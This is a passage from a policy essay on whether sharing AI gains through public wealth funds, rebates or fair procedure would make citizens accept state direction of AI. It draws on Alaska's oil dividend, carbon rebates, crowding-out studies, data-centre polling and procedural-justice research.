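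In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The money might also reach people through Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the talks were very early and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour.

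Little seems to have happened since. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump was asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Nolan adds that in June Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. The company has instead proposed investment accounts for everybody, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

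Other countries have also begun to plan AI-focused funds, including South Korea, Canada, Britain and Saudi Arabia, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. South Korea's government designed its 150-trillion-won National Growth Fund, which backs AI, chips and other strategic industries, to include a part that ordinary people could invest in. Koreans would buy a share with their own savings, whereas the American plans would give people one. A family without savings would get nothing from the Korean arrangement, and a family that invested could lose money.

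### What a household would receive

The yearly payment to each person depends on three numbers:

payment = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ number of residents

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises everyone more than $1,000 a year at a payout rate of 5%. The United States has about 340 million residents, so each person's share of a $7 trillion fund would be about $20,600. A 5% payout on that share would be about $1,030 a year, and a more cautious 4% payout would be about $820.

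These figures depend on share prices, which fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's stake in Intel, which cost $8.9 billion, rose to as much as $61 billion and then dropped to about $41 billion within weeks. The table shows the Sanders fund after a similar fall of one-third and after a fall of one-half. The last two rows show the value of a 5% gift from OpenAI alone, at its March valuation of $852 billion, and of 5% gifts from every company in Sanders's estimate.

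| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, June 2026 estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 | $1,030 |
| Sanders bill, prices down by a third | $4.7 trillion | $13,700 | $550 | $690 |
| Sanders bill, prices down by half | $3.5 trillion | $10,300 | $410 | $515 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | $6 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 | $103 |

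Under the Sanders bill, a crash in share prices would quickly reduce payouts to households. The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average month-end value over a single year, so if prices halved midway through the year, the payout would be about a quarter lower that year and half the original amount the next. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear any losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to count on $1,030 would receive $515.

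Even the full payment would replace less than 2% of the income of someone who lost a $60,000-a-year job to AI. But the payment would probably grow if AI replaced a great many workers, the outcome people fear most, because the companies that supplied the AI would likely be worth far more. Shares in AI companies are therefore reasonable insurance against widespread job loss from AI, but they would make a financial bust worse for the people who relied on them.

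### A gain that people notice and can count on

Four features of a plan are likely to affect whether it makes people more willing to accept state direction: whether they can see the gain, have a right to it, receive it before they lose anything to AI, and get a say.

| Plan | Is the gain visible? | Right or favour? | Before the losses? | Does it carry a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Yes, if Congress chooses cash | The public's ownership is a matter of law, but Congress sets the payment | Shares within months, cash later | A commission votes for the public |
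| OpenAI's fund | Yes, if it pays citizens directly | Undecided | Undecided, and slow under Altman's tax | Undecided |
| Voluntary stake | Hardly, at $5 or so a year from OpenAI | A favour from companies | Possibly, but very small | Undecided |
| Existing federal stake in Intel | No | No right to any payment | The government holds the shares but pays citizens nothing | Officials promised non-voting shares |

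Visibility matters because, as Easton argued, people credit the authorities with a benefit only when they can connect the two. The Intel stake does not meet this condition. Even after its value fell in the autumn, it was worth about $32 billion more than the government had paid, or $94 for each resident, but no resident received a cheque. Schena explains that income from the federal government's shareholdings goes back to the government with no set purpose. A yearly payment from a named fund would be much easier to notice than slightly better public services.

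A legal right to payment is more dependable than a voluntary gift, because companies that choose to give shares can decide how much to give and may expect something in return. Sanders's bill would settle the ownership by law but let Congress decide the yearly payment, so Congress could redirect the money whenever it needed to cover a budget shortfall. A law that fixed both the payment and who receives it would give citizens a stronger claim than any of the current plans.

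All the plans are already late for some people. Lichtenberg reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak, though AI may not be the only cause. These developers would get the same payment as someone whose job was safe, although Anthropic's proposal would put people with exposed jobs first.

None of the American plans gives citizens a vote of their own. Lichtenberg described the Sanders bill as granting voting rights to ordinary Americans, but under the published text the commission would cast the votes. Citizens could influence it only by electing the politicians who draw up the lists of candidates, choose from them and confirm the members. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. If a fund paid dividends but gave citizens no say in how it voted, they could become less powerful even though they were better off.

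### A regulator that owns shares

The main objection to all these plans is that a government profiting from AI companies has a reason not to restrain them. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who points out that the federal government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. DeHaven doubts that it could do all this neutrally as a part-owner. David Sacks similarly warned of "corporate-government fusion".

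Suppose a safety agency blocked a new model, and the order lowered the value of AI companies by 10%. The Sanders fund would lose $700 billion on paper, and the 5% payment would fall by about $103 a person. Officials would feel some pressure to avoid that loss, and voters would have a personal reason to dislike the order. The same fall in the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI would cost each resident about 63 cents a year. That is too little to make citizens hesitate over safety rules, but a stake that small wouldn't win many of them over either. The plans can reduce the conflict between public payments and safety rules, but they can't remove it without also removing the benefit to the public.

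A government stake in AI companies would strengthen a motive that officials already have to protect them. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry, partly because he sees it as driving the stock market. Other ways of sharing the gains, such as a tax on AI companies' profits, would also give the state an interest in the companies' success.

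One remedy is to have separate trustees hold the shares. The Sanders bill bars commissioners from owning AI stock and from working for an AI company for five years after they leave. Under the bill, directors could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of being sued by other shareholders. In principle, the public's shares could therefore help slow AI down, one of Sanders's stated aims. But even with trustees, Congress would still have an interest in a larger payout, and it also writes the laws that govern AI companies.

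The bill also limits what the commission could do about a race between companies by forbidding it to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' behaviour. The rule is meant to prevent a government-run cartel, but it would probably also stop the commission from making several laboratories slow down together. The commission could slow one laboratory, but the others could then move ahead. A joint slowdown would still need regulation, where the conflict of interest matters most.

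Non-voting shares address a different worry, that politicians will meddle in the companies. When the government was negotiating its Intel stake in 2025, Lutnick promised that it would hold non-voting shares and would not interfere in the business (Fortune, 2025). But the government still gains when non-voting shares rise in value, so it still has a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently. Non-voting shares may not prevent political influence either. Some analysts feared that other companies would order Intel's chips to please the president.

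Spreading the fund across the whole economy, as OpenAI proposes, is a better answer to the conflict of interest. If AI developers made up a tenth of the fund, a 10% fall in their value would reduce the fund's value by only 1%. The fund would also lose money if a dangerous model damaged banks, hospitals or airlines whose shares it owned, so it would have some financial reason to favour safety. However, if most of the profits from AI went to a few developers, citizens would receive much less of them. The fund would also gain whenever other businesses profited from AI, so it would still have some reason to favour rapid adoption.

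Public ownership could also make it harder to let a failing company go bankrupt. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for a rescue, but Congress could find other money, and millions of people with a dividend at stake might want it to. Some Democrats are trying to rule out rescues. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) describes a House resolution of 29 October against rescuing AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's plan for a similar one in the Senate. The House resolution would not be binding even if it passed.

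### Taking shares from investors

Critics also object to the Sanders bill on property-rights grounds. DeHaven argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to private investors. The American Action Forum objects that the bill would override company rules on who must approve new shares, including rules that require a shareholder vote.

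Sanders replies that the companies built AI on a public resource, since they trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations without permission or payment. This is a fair argument for some compensation, but it does not explain why the amount should be half the stock. The bill would also take the same share from developers and chipmakers. A developer that trained a model on millions of people's writing may owe them something, but a chipmaker that sold the developer its processors owes them much less.

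The number of people who would resent the loss depends on who owns the shares. According to Gardels, the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all stocks, so most voters would probably gain more from the fund than they lost. That may help explain why most of Verasight's respondents supported the transfer of stock. But people with pensions invested in these companies would lose some of their savings, and opponents may find them easier to mobilise than the far larger number who would gain a little.

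The objection about investment is harder to answer, because AI companies constantly need new money and the bill would tax them each time they raised it. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion of that, because they would not pay more than their shares were worth. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than they had before.

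Shareholders would therefore avoid raising money unless they expected a very high return. Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad and that American AI would fall behind. The bill includes rules to catch companies that move their headquarters only on paper, but it cannot make investors fund new laboratories in the United States. People who want AI development to slow might welcome less investment, but a fund that discouraged investment would probably be worth less than $7 trillion. A government that had justified its AI programme by rivalry with China would also find it hard to keep its promises both to compete and to share the gains.

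## Whether sharing gains buys acceptance

The plans for an AI wealth fund assume that people will accept a programme more readily if it pays them. Governments and companies have tried such payments with oil money, carbon taxes, nuclear waste, wind farms and lost jobs. Payments won strong loyalty in one case, went almost unnoticed in another, and in a third turned people against a project they had been willing to accept.

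### Alaska's oil dividend

The fund that Altman proposed copies Alaska's. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017) traces Alaska's fund to 1969, when the state earned $900 million, three times its annual budget, from selling oil leases. The state soon spent the money, and many residents felt that politicians had wasted it. So in 1976 Alaska amended its constitution to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and lease payments into a Permanent Fund, which can only invest them. From 1982 the state paid out about half of the fund's yearly earnings in equal shares to all residents, including children. By 2016 it had paid about $21 billion, in yearly amounts of roughly $300 to $2,100 per person.

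Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped it would create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. An advisory vote tested that hope on 14 September 1999, the date set by the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999). The state had a large deficit, and Alaskans voted on whether to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. According to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, the Democratic governor and most members of the Republican-controlled legislature backed the plan. The official case for it, the Alaska Division of Elections' *Alaska Special Election Statement in Support* (1999), promised dividends of more than $1,700 that year and the next, a dip to $1,300 in 2002, and growth after that.

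Voters rejected the plan 83% to 17%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. A temporary loss of about $400 a year was enough to make them reject a plan that the leaders of both parties backed. The legislature already had the legal power to spend the earnings without their approval, but Marks found that by 2017 it had spent no substantial amount on anything except dividends and protecting the fund against inflation.

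The vote is excellent evidence that Alaskans supported the dividend, but it doesn't show that the dividend made them support oil development. Hammond expected it to, because people would want projects that paid royalties into the fund. Marks writes that Hammond was right, but cites no opinion data. Alaskans had stronger reasons than the dividend to favour oil. It supplied nearly 90% of the state's revenue in 1980, the year Alaska abolished its income tax.

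The dividend also depends little on new oil. If a new field brings the state $1 billion in royalties, the fund receives $250 million, which at a 5% return earns $12.5 million a year. Half of that, shared among some 730,000 residents, is less than $9 each. Most of the dividend comes from investments outside Alaska, so a resident could oppose every new well and still expect a cheque. The Sanders fund would hold shares in the AI companies themselves, giving Americans a much more direct interest in the industry's success than Alaskans get from a new oil field. It might therefore do more to build both support for AI development and opposition to restraining it.

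Even in Alaska, the recipients could not always protect their payments. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings, which go into a separate account, according to an Alaska Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, leaving $1,022 a person, a veto the court upheld a year later, according to *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full amount. The Sanders bill has the same weakness because it would leave the yearly payment to Congress.

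Alaskans nevertheless remain attached to the dividend and its equal payments. The Economic Security Project, which was interested in the dividend as a model for a basic income, commissioned a survey of 1,004 Alaskan voters. Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes* reports that 90% wanted the money to go to all full-time residents and 79% called it an important source of income for people in their community.

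### Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland

Carbon rebates are a harder test than Alaska's dividend because people also pay the tax that funds them. A government taxes fossil fuels and returns much of the money to the public. People who use less fuel than average come out ahead, which ought to make the tax popular with most households. In a 2022 *Nature Climate Change* paper, *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues tested this in Canada and Switzerland, then the only countries with such rebates.

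In April 2019, Canada's federal government began charging for carbon in provinces that lacked an adequate scheme of their own, and rebates gave about 80% of households there more than they paid. Researchers interviewed 3,313 people in five provinces in February 2019 and re-interviewed them up to four times, before and after the rebates arrived. The last round, in May 2020, included 899 of them. In the two provinces surveyed that had the rebate, Ontario and Saskatchewan, support for carbon pricing changed little. It ended within two percentage points of where it began in Ontario, and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, but only to 32%.

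One reason is that many people did not know they had been paid. The rebate came as a credit on one adult's income tax return, and just after the first payments only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess in Ontario was 149 Canadian dollars, while the true average was 217. Those who knew about the rebate guessed 198 on average, so most of the error came from people who did not know they had received it. In Saskatchewan, where the true average was 444 dollars, even people who knew about the rebate guessed only 315.

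Telling people the size of their rebate did not increase their support for the carbon charge. Late in 2019 the researchers showed a random half of 605 respondents in the two provinces a copy of a tax form with their own rebate filled in. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but became less likely to believe that it covered what the charge cost them, by 0.14 points on a scale from −1 to 1. This change was mostly among supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the policy. The form did not show what people had paid in carbon charges, so perhaps they compared the exact rebate with an exaggerated idea of that cost.

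Party loyalty affected support for carbon pricing far more than money did. By May 2020, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservative supporters, although the same rebate rules applied to both groups. Verasight found that Republicans liked the Sanders stock plan less once they heard it was his, which suggests that an AI dividend could also divide people by party.

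Switzerland's rebate was older and less controversial, but people noticed it even less. Every resident gets the same discount on health insurance, 5.35 francs a month in 2019. Although the scheme was then more than ten years old, 85% of 1,050 people surveyed did not know that the carbon tax reduced their health bill. The researchers asked a random half of them to fetch their insurance forms and look. This modestly raised support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for even a small increase. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

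The obvious remedy was to make the rebate more visible. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) noted that the federal government was already planning to do this, and from July 2022 Canadians received the rebate every three months, separately from their tax refund. The change did not save the consumer carbon charge. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and the Liberal Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, set the charge to zero from 1 April as one of his first acts. The last rebates went out that month. Carbon pricing for large industrial emitters stayed in place.

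Canadians gave up a payment that most of them profited from, while Alaskans had refused to give up a quarter of theirs. The most likely explanation is that Alaskans saw no cost to themselves, since oil companies paid the royalties and the state charged no income tax. Canadians saw the carbon charge every time they bought petrol, but the rebate only four times a year. An AI fund that held company shares would resemble Alaska's at first, because few households would notice where the shares came from. But if people blame AI for higher electricity bills or lost jobs, they will weigh the dividend against those losses, as Canadians weighed their rebate against the carbon charge.

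### The Swiss nuclear waste site

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors would weaken their sense of civic duty and make them less willing to give. Most economists disagreed. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) recounts that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both assumed payment adds a reason to give without weakening the donor's altruism, so a higher price would always bring in more blood.

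Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the claim on a much less welcome request. In 1993 the Swiss authorities were considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for nuclear waste. The two economists asked 305 residents whether they would accept it, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had also decided to compensate every resident, with up to $8,700 each, and acceptance fell to 24.6%. In a second survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), which adds that the amount made no difference. When the researchers raised the sum for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

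The usual name for this effect is crowding out. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, defines it as a fall in people's inner motivation to do something when somebody pays them more for it or regulates them more strictly. Money still attracts some people in the ordinary way, so the result depends on which effect is larger:

change in acceptance = share won over by the money − share put off by the offer

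In the first survey, acceptance fell by 26.2 percentage points when money was offered, so the offer put off at least 26.2% of residents, and more if it won anyone over. On this interpretation, many villagers had agreed because the waste had to go somewhere and they felt a duty to the country. The offer led them to consider the price instead, and at that price they preferred to refuse.

Another explanation is that residents took the offer as a sign of danger. A villager who had thought the site safe might reason that nobody pays thousands of dollars a year for the right to build something harmless. But when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents about this, only about 6% said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. Acceptance also stayed about the same when the offer was raised, although a bigger offer should have frightened people more if this explanation were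 right. Neither argument is decisive, because people may not know why they changed their minds, and a larger sum could have frightened some residents while attracting as many others.

A government would need a different remedy for each explanation. If the offer frightens people, publishing independent safety tests before any talk of money should help. If it offends them, tests will not help, but changing the form of the benefit might, for example by funding a school instead of paying each voter. Governments have used both kinds of payment, and Japan has long given money to towns that host nuclear plants.

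The surveys were also hypothetical, and people who answer the same question twice may feel they should respond to whatever changed. Even so, a fall of 26 points is hard to dismiss. The result matters most for an AI programme that a government presents as a patriotic duty, because payment can weaken the motive of people who agreed for their country's sake. It matters less for a company that builds a data centre for profit, which has much less of that goodwill to lose.

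### Part-owners and displaced workers

Owning part of a project may be less offensive than taking a payment from it. In a 2011 study in *Energy Policy*, Fabian David Musall and Onno Kuik compared two towns in Saxony, in eastern Germany. The community co-owned the wind turbines near Zschadraß, while a commercial company owned those near Nossen. Residents of Zschadraß were consistently more positive about their local turbines, and about wind energy in general, than those in Nossen.

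The comparison covers only two towns, and people in Zschadraß may have set up a community project because they already liked wind power. A share also provides income, as a payment does, but adds some control and the feeling that the turbines belong to the town. The American AI plans would pass on the income but leave control to a commission or to nobody in particular, so if control won people over in Saxony, a national fund would not have the same effect.

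A dividend of $1,000 is nearly irrelevant to people who lose their jobs. The closest evidence on them comes from trade. Under trade adjustment assistance, the US Department of Labor gave retraining and income support to workers it certified as having lost their jobs to foreign competition. *Costly Jobs*, a 2011 paper by the political scientist Yotam Margalit in the *American Political Science Review*, examined the programme by comparing local job losses with the change in George W. Bush's vote between 2000 and 2004. Voters punished Bush more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially when companies moved work abroad, than for jobs lost for other reasons. The punishment was milder in places where the government had certified more of the affected workers for help.

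People who resent losing work to foreigners may resent losing it to machines just as much, so help for displaced workers could plausibly protect a government that promotes AI. In Margalit's study, such help softened the voters' reaction but did not remove it, and places where more workers qualified may have differed in other ways too. Certifying that AI caused a job loss would also be harder. An official can establish that a factory closed and its products are now imported, but it is much harder to show that a firm stopped hiring junior programmers because of AI, and a worker who was never hired has no job loss to certify.

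### When sharing has worked

Together, these cases suggest that sharing gains wins acceptance when people notice the benefit, receive it early, own part of what produces it, and don't feel that somebody is buying their consent.

The evidence for the first condition is the strongest, though Canada's experience shows that a visible benefit may not be enough when the cost is more visible. The evidence for ownership is suggestive, since Alaskans regard the dividend as a share of their own wealth and the people of Zschadraß did own part of their turbines. The case for paying early is mostly an inference. Alaska's first dividend arrived five years after the oil began to flow, while Canada's rebate arrived within months of the charge, so speed alone does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But timing affects whether a payment feels like a bribe. Residents who first hear of the money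 when a developer needs permission to build have good reason to see it as the price of their consent, whereas a dividend guaranteed by law is paid whatever their town decides.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres are the part of the AI industry where these conditions matter most today, because the benefits spread across the country while the noise, the buildings and the demand for power stay in one place. In February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). By June and July, 61% were opposed and 14% in favour, according to the centre's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, so individuals did change their minds. Republican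 opposition rose from 39% to 54%. Americans' views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same period.

This opposition has consequences. Researchers at Caltech counted more than 50 counties that had banned data centres, most of them for a short period, and at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres.

When people picture a data centre nearby, they think of drawbacks more often than benefits. In a survey of 1,000 people, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% said that higher energy or water prices would be on their mind and 50.4% mentioned harm to the environment. Only 27.1% mentioned jobs and 26.7% tax revenue. Yet the benefits can be large. In Mecklenburg County, Virginia, taxes from a data centre complex supply about a quarter of the county's budget, according to Cardinal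 News (2026). They helped pay for a new high school and allowed the county to cut its property tax rate. Household incomes there used to be slightly lower than in the neighbouring county, and are now about 5% higher. However, parents may not know that the data centre helped pay for the school unless somebody tells them.

Data centres may raise local electricity bills less than people fear. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found that monthly bills in postal areas with a data centre were about $2.09 higher than in areas without one, on an average bill of about $164. When it compared only areas that had similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to $0.90, which could be due to chance. But this method would miss any increase that data centres caused across the whole grid, because areas without one would pay it too.

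Electricity prices may also matter less to people than they say. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans from November 2025. People who expected a data centre to lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. But people who expect higher prices also tend to expect pollution and a worse place to live. Accounting for these other beliefs cut the link with prices by about half, and expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. The poll predates the sharp turn in opinion in 2026, and "quality of life" is broad enough to include a good deal of simple dislike of data centres.

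The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked more than 3,200 adults whether they would support a data centre in their community. It asked the 2,642 who did not what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, about ten years' worth of the payment Sanders has promised from the AI fund, and 22% would accept nothing below $1 million. Richer people wanted more, with a median of $50,000 among households earning over $150,000. A $10,000 rebate would cost $240 million in a county of median size and, if people meant what they said, would raise support from about 17% to nearly 60%.

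Most of the opponents named a price, but this does not necessarily contradict the Swiss result, because the institute put the question only to people who were not supporters. It could not have detected supporters whom the offer put off. So few Americans favour a local data centre to begin with that there is also little civic willingness for payment to crowd out. And people who name a price in a survey may still refuse it when a developer offers it at a public meeting.

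Preventing the burdens that data centres place on households is cheaper than compensating for them, and it seems to raise support. thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026) reports a survey by the Centre for Net Zero, the research arm of the energy company Octopus Energy. Only 22% supported data centres on the standard terms, which pass the cost of local grid upgrades on to household bills. Support rose to 43%, still short of a majority, when data centres had to give up power before homes did whenever the grid was short.

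Public support for data centres also depends on who operates them. Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, ran an experiment in Germany that varied the features of proposed data centres, including their effect on electricity prices. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial price rise. Reminding people of the case for digital independence raised support only marginally. A government might therefore gain more support by choosing an operator people regard as their own than by paying residents to accept a foreign one, though the experiment compared companies, not states.

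Some opposition to data centres has little to do with the buildings themselves. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes an August 2026 poll of 2,007 adults in which data centres had the least support of ten kinds of local development, and 49% would rather leave otherwise useless land empty than put one on it. Support varied with the data centre's purpose, even though the servers make much the same noise in each case. Americans favoured building more data centres for banking, video and photo storage by 42% to 24%, and for government data by 37% to 26%, but were split on those for training AI models, with 31% in favour and 33% against. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People judged the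 other facilities on their merits, but used the data centre to judge the AI industry. A rebate can make up for a higher electricity bill, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who think the technology itself is dangerous.

For such people, rules may increase acceptance more than money does. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters safeguards on AI, support for banning a local data centre fell by 19 points without any payment. Many voters also want promises about costs to be legally binding. The Rainey Center found that 61% wanted Congress to make the industry's Ratepayer Protection Pledge a federal law, while 15% thought the voluntary version was enough.

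President Trump has taken the opposite approach and accused communities that refuse data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). In one August poll, 75% of registered voters were opposed. Part of their complaint may be about how officials make the decisions. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted arguments against data centres on Reddit into four groups, and the second-largest, with 34.2% of the comments, concerned secrecy and community resistance. Reddit users are not typical citizens, but residents who learn of a project only after officials have signed the contract are likely to see any later payment as hush money.

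## Fair procedure, public voice and secrecy

Some of the anger about data centres concerns how officials approve them, and a rebate doesn't address that. If people care about procedure for its own sake, a government could win acceptance for an AI programme by making its decisions fairly, even among people who lose out from them. Fair procedure would cost much less than a dividend, but it would be difficult with frontier AI because governments want to keep much of the work secret.

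### Tyler's account of fair treatment

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people will accept a decision that goes against them if they think the authority reached it fairly. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he divides this judgement into how the authority decides, which covers voice and neutrality, and how it treats people, which covers respect and trust in its motives.

Suppose a ministry refuses to let a small developer release an AI model. The developer had a voice if it could argue its case before the decision was made. The ministry was neutral if it relied on the facts and applied the same tests to the developer's larger rivals. It showed respect if its officials were polite and took the developer's legal rights seriously. Its motives were trustworthy if the officials were trying to be fair rather than to protect a favoured company. A developer treated this way would still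 lose money, but Tyler would expect it to think that the ministry had the right to decide, and therefore to comply even when nobody was checking.

The main evidence is in Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984. Tyler asked them about the police and courts, any recent dealings with either, and how far they obeyed the law. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and people who thought the procedures fair were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate. Tyler interviewed 804 of the respondents again a year later to see whether changes in attitude went with changes in behaviour. The repeat interviews make this better evidence than a single survey, although it still depends on people being honest about breaking the law.

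Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?*, based on the same interviews, examined the 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Their judgements of fairness depended on seven things, including the authorities' honesty, the chance to state their case, the quality of the decision and the opportunity to correct mistakes. How much each one mattered varied with the kind of encounter but not with the kind of person. This is encouraging for a government facing a divided public, because the same procedure might satisfy people who agree on little else.

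Tyler also found that, after accounting for how favourable the outcome was, judgements of fairness explained another 24% of the differences in people's satisfaction and in their opinions of the authorities. Favourable outcomes and treatment explained only about 1% beyond what fairness did. These judgements covered the fairness of the outcome as well as the procedure, and people who thought one was fair usually thought the other was too, so the figures exaggerate the importance of procedure alone.

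### Procedure against outcome

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments by a Swedish team, mostly on high school students, testing whether governments can win acceptance through the way they make decisions. In some, people said whether they wanted their town to ban religious symbols in schools, then read that voters, politicians or experts had decided for or against a ban. In others, the researchers gave school classes money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how each class decided. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

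In all 27 experiments, people accepted the decision more readily when it was the one they had wanted, but the procedure made a measurable overall difference in only seven.

The team then repeated the test on 1,001 Swedish adults, using a proposed local ban on begging. They calculated the effects as follows:

effect of procedure on acceptance = (A × B) + E

effect of outcome on acceptance = (C × B) + D

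A is how much a referendum, compared with a decision by local politicians, raised people's rating of the process as fair. C is how much getting their preferred outcome raised the same rating. B is how strongly perceived fairness was linked to acceptance. E and D are the effects of procedure and outcome on acceptance that did not pass through perceived fairness. All the scales run from 0 to 1. The results were:

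procedure: (0.123 × 0.467) − 0.034 ≈ 0.02

outcome: (0.258 × 0.467) + 0.295 ≈ 0.42

Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by about 42% of the scale, while holding a referendum raised it by about 2%, which could be due to chance. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found, in two experiments on the general population, that people who got the decision they wanted considered it much more acceptable.

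The value of B shows that, as Tyler argued, people who think a process is fair are much more willing to accept its result. But getting the outcome they wanted raised people's opinion of the process about twice as much as the referendum did. Anyone relying on a survey that asks only how fair a process seemed will therefore attribute some of the outcome's effect to the procedure.

In a separate study, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention, which those who disliked the decision seldom did.

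Tyler's claim holds best for decisions about particular people. The Chicago interviews concerned encounters with police officers and judges, whereas the Swedish experiments concerned decisions that bind a whole town or class. State direction of AI involves both kinds of decision. A developer denied a licence is in much the same position as Tyler's respondents. But a voter who dislikes a national AI project is more like those on the losing side in the Swedish experiments, and a public hearing will probably not win that voter over.

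Neutrality also seems to matter more than voice. In one experiment, the organisers cheated in some classes by making pupils vote again when the organisers' preferred option lost. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in classes where they didn't cheat, more than half the effect of pupils getting the outcome they preferred (0.249). In two other experiments, letting classes discuss the choice before deciding hardly increased acceptance of the result. The cheating experiment involved only 210 pupils, but it suggests that a government rigging a decision can reduce acceptance more than another round of consultation can raise it.

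Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over many years, which experiments on single decisions could not detect. In Easton's terms, fairness may add to diffuse support even when it does little for the decision at hand. They also quote a warning from MacCoun (2005), in a review of procedural justice research, that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation. If the Swedish results are right, a government would find it hard to manipulate people with one well-run hearing.

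### Citizens' assemblies

A national AI programme could not give everybody a hearing. One substitute is a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who hear from experts, discuss an issue and recommend what to do. Few people take part, so its value for public acceptance depends on how everyone else reacts.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested this in *Scaling Up?* on 1,309 people in Ireland, where assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage had made people familiar with them. Respondents said whether they wanted a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, and then read that the decision had gone against them. Some read that an assembly had recommended the same decision. Others read that an assembly had sided with them but that parliament or the voters had overruled it. The rest read nothing about an assembly.

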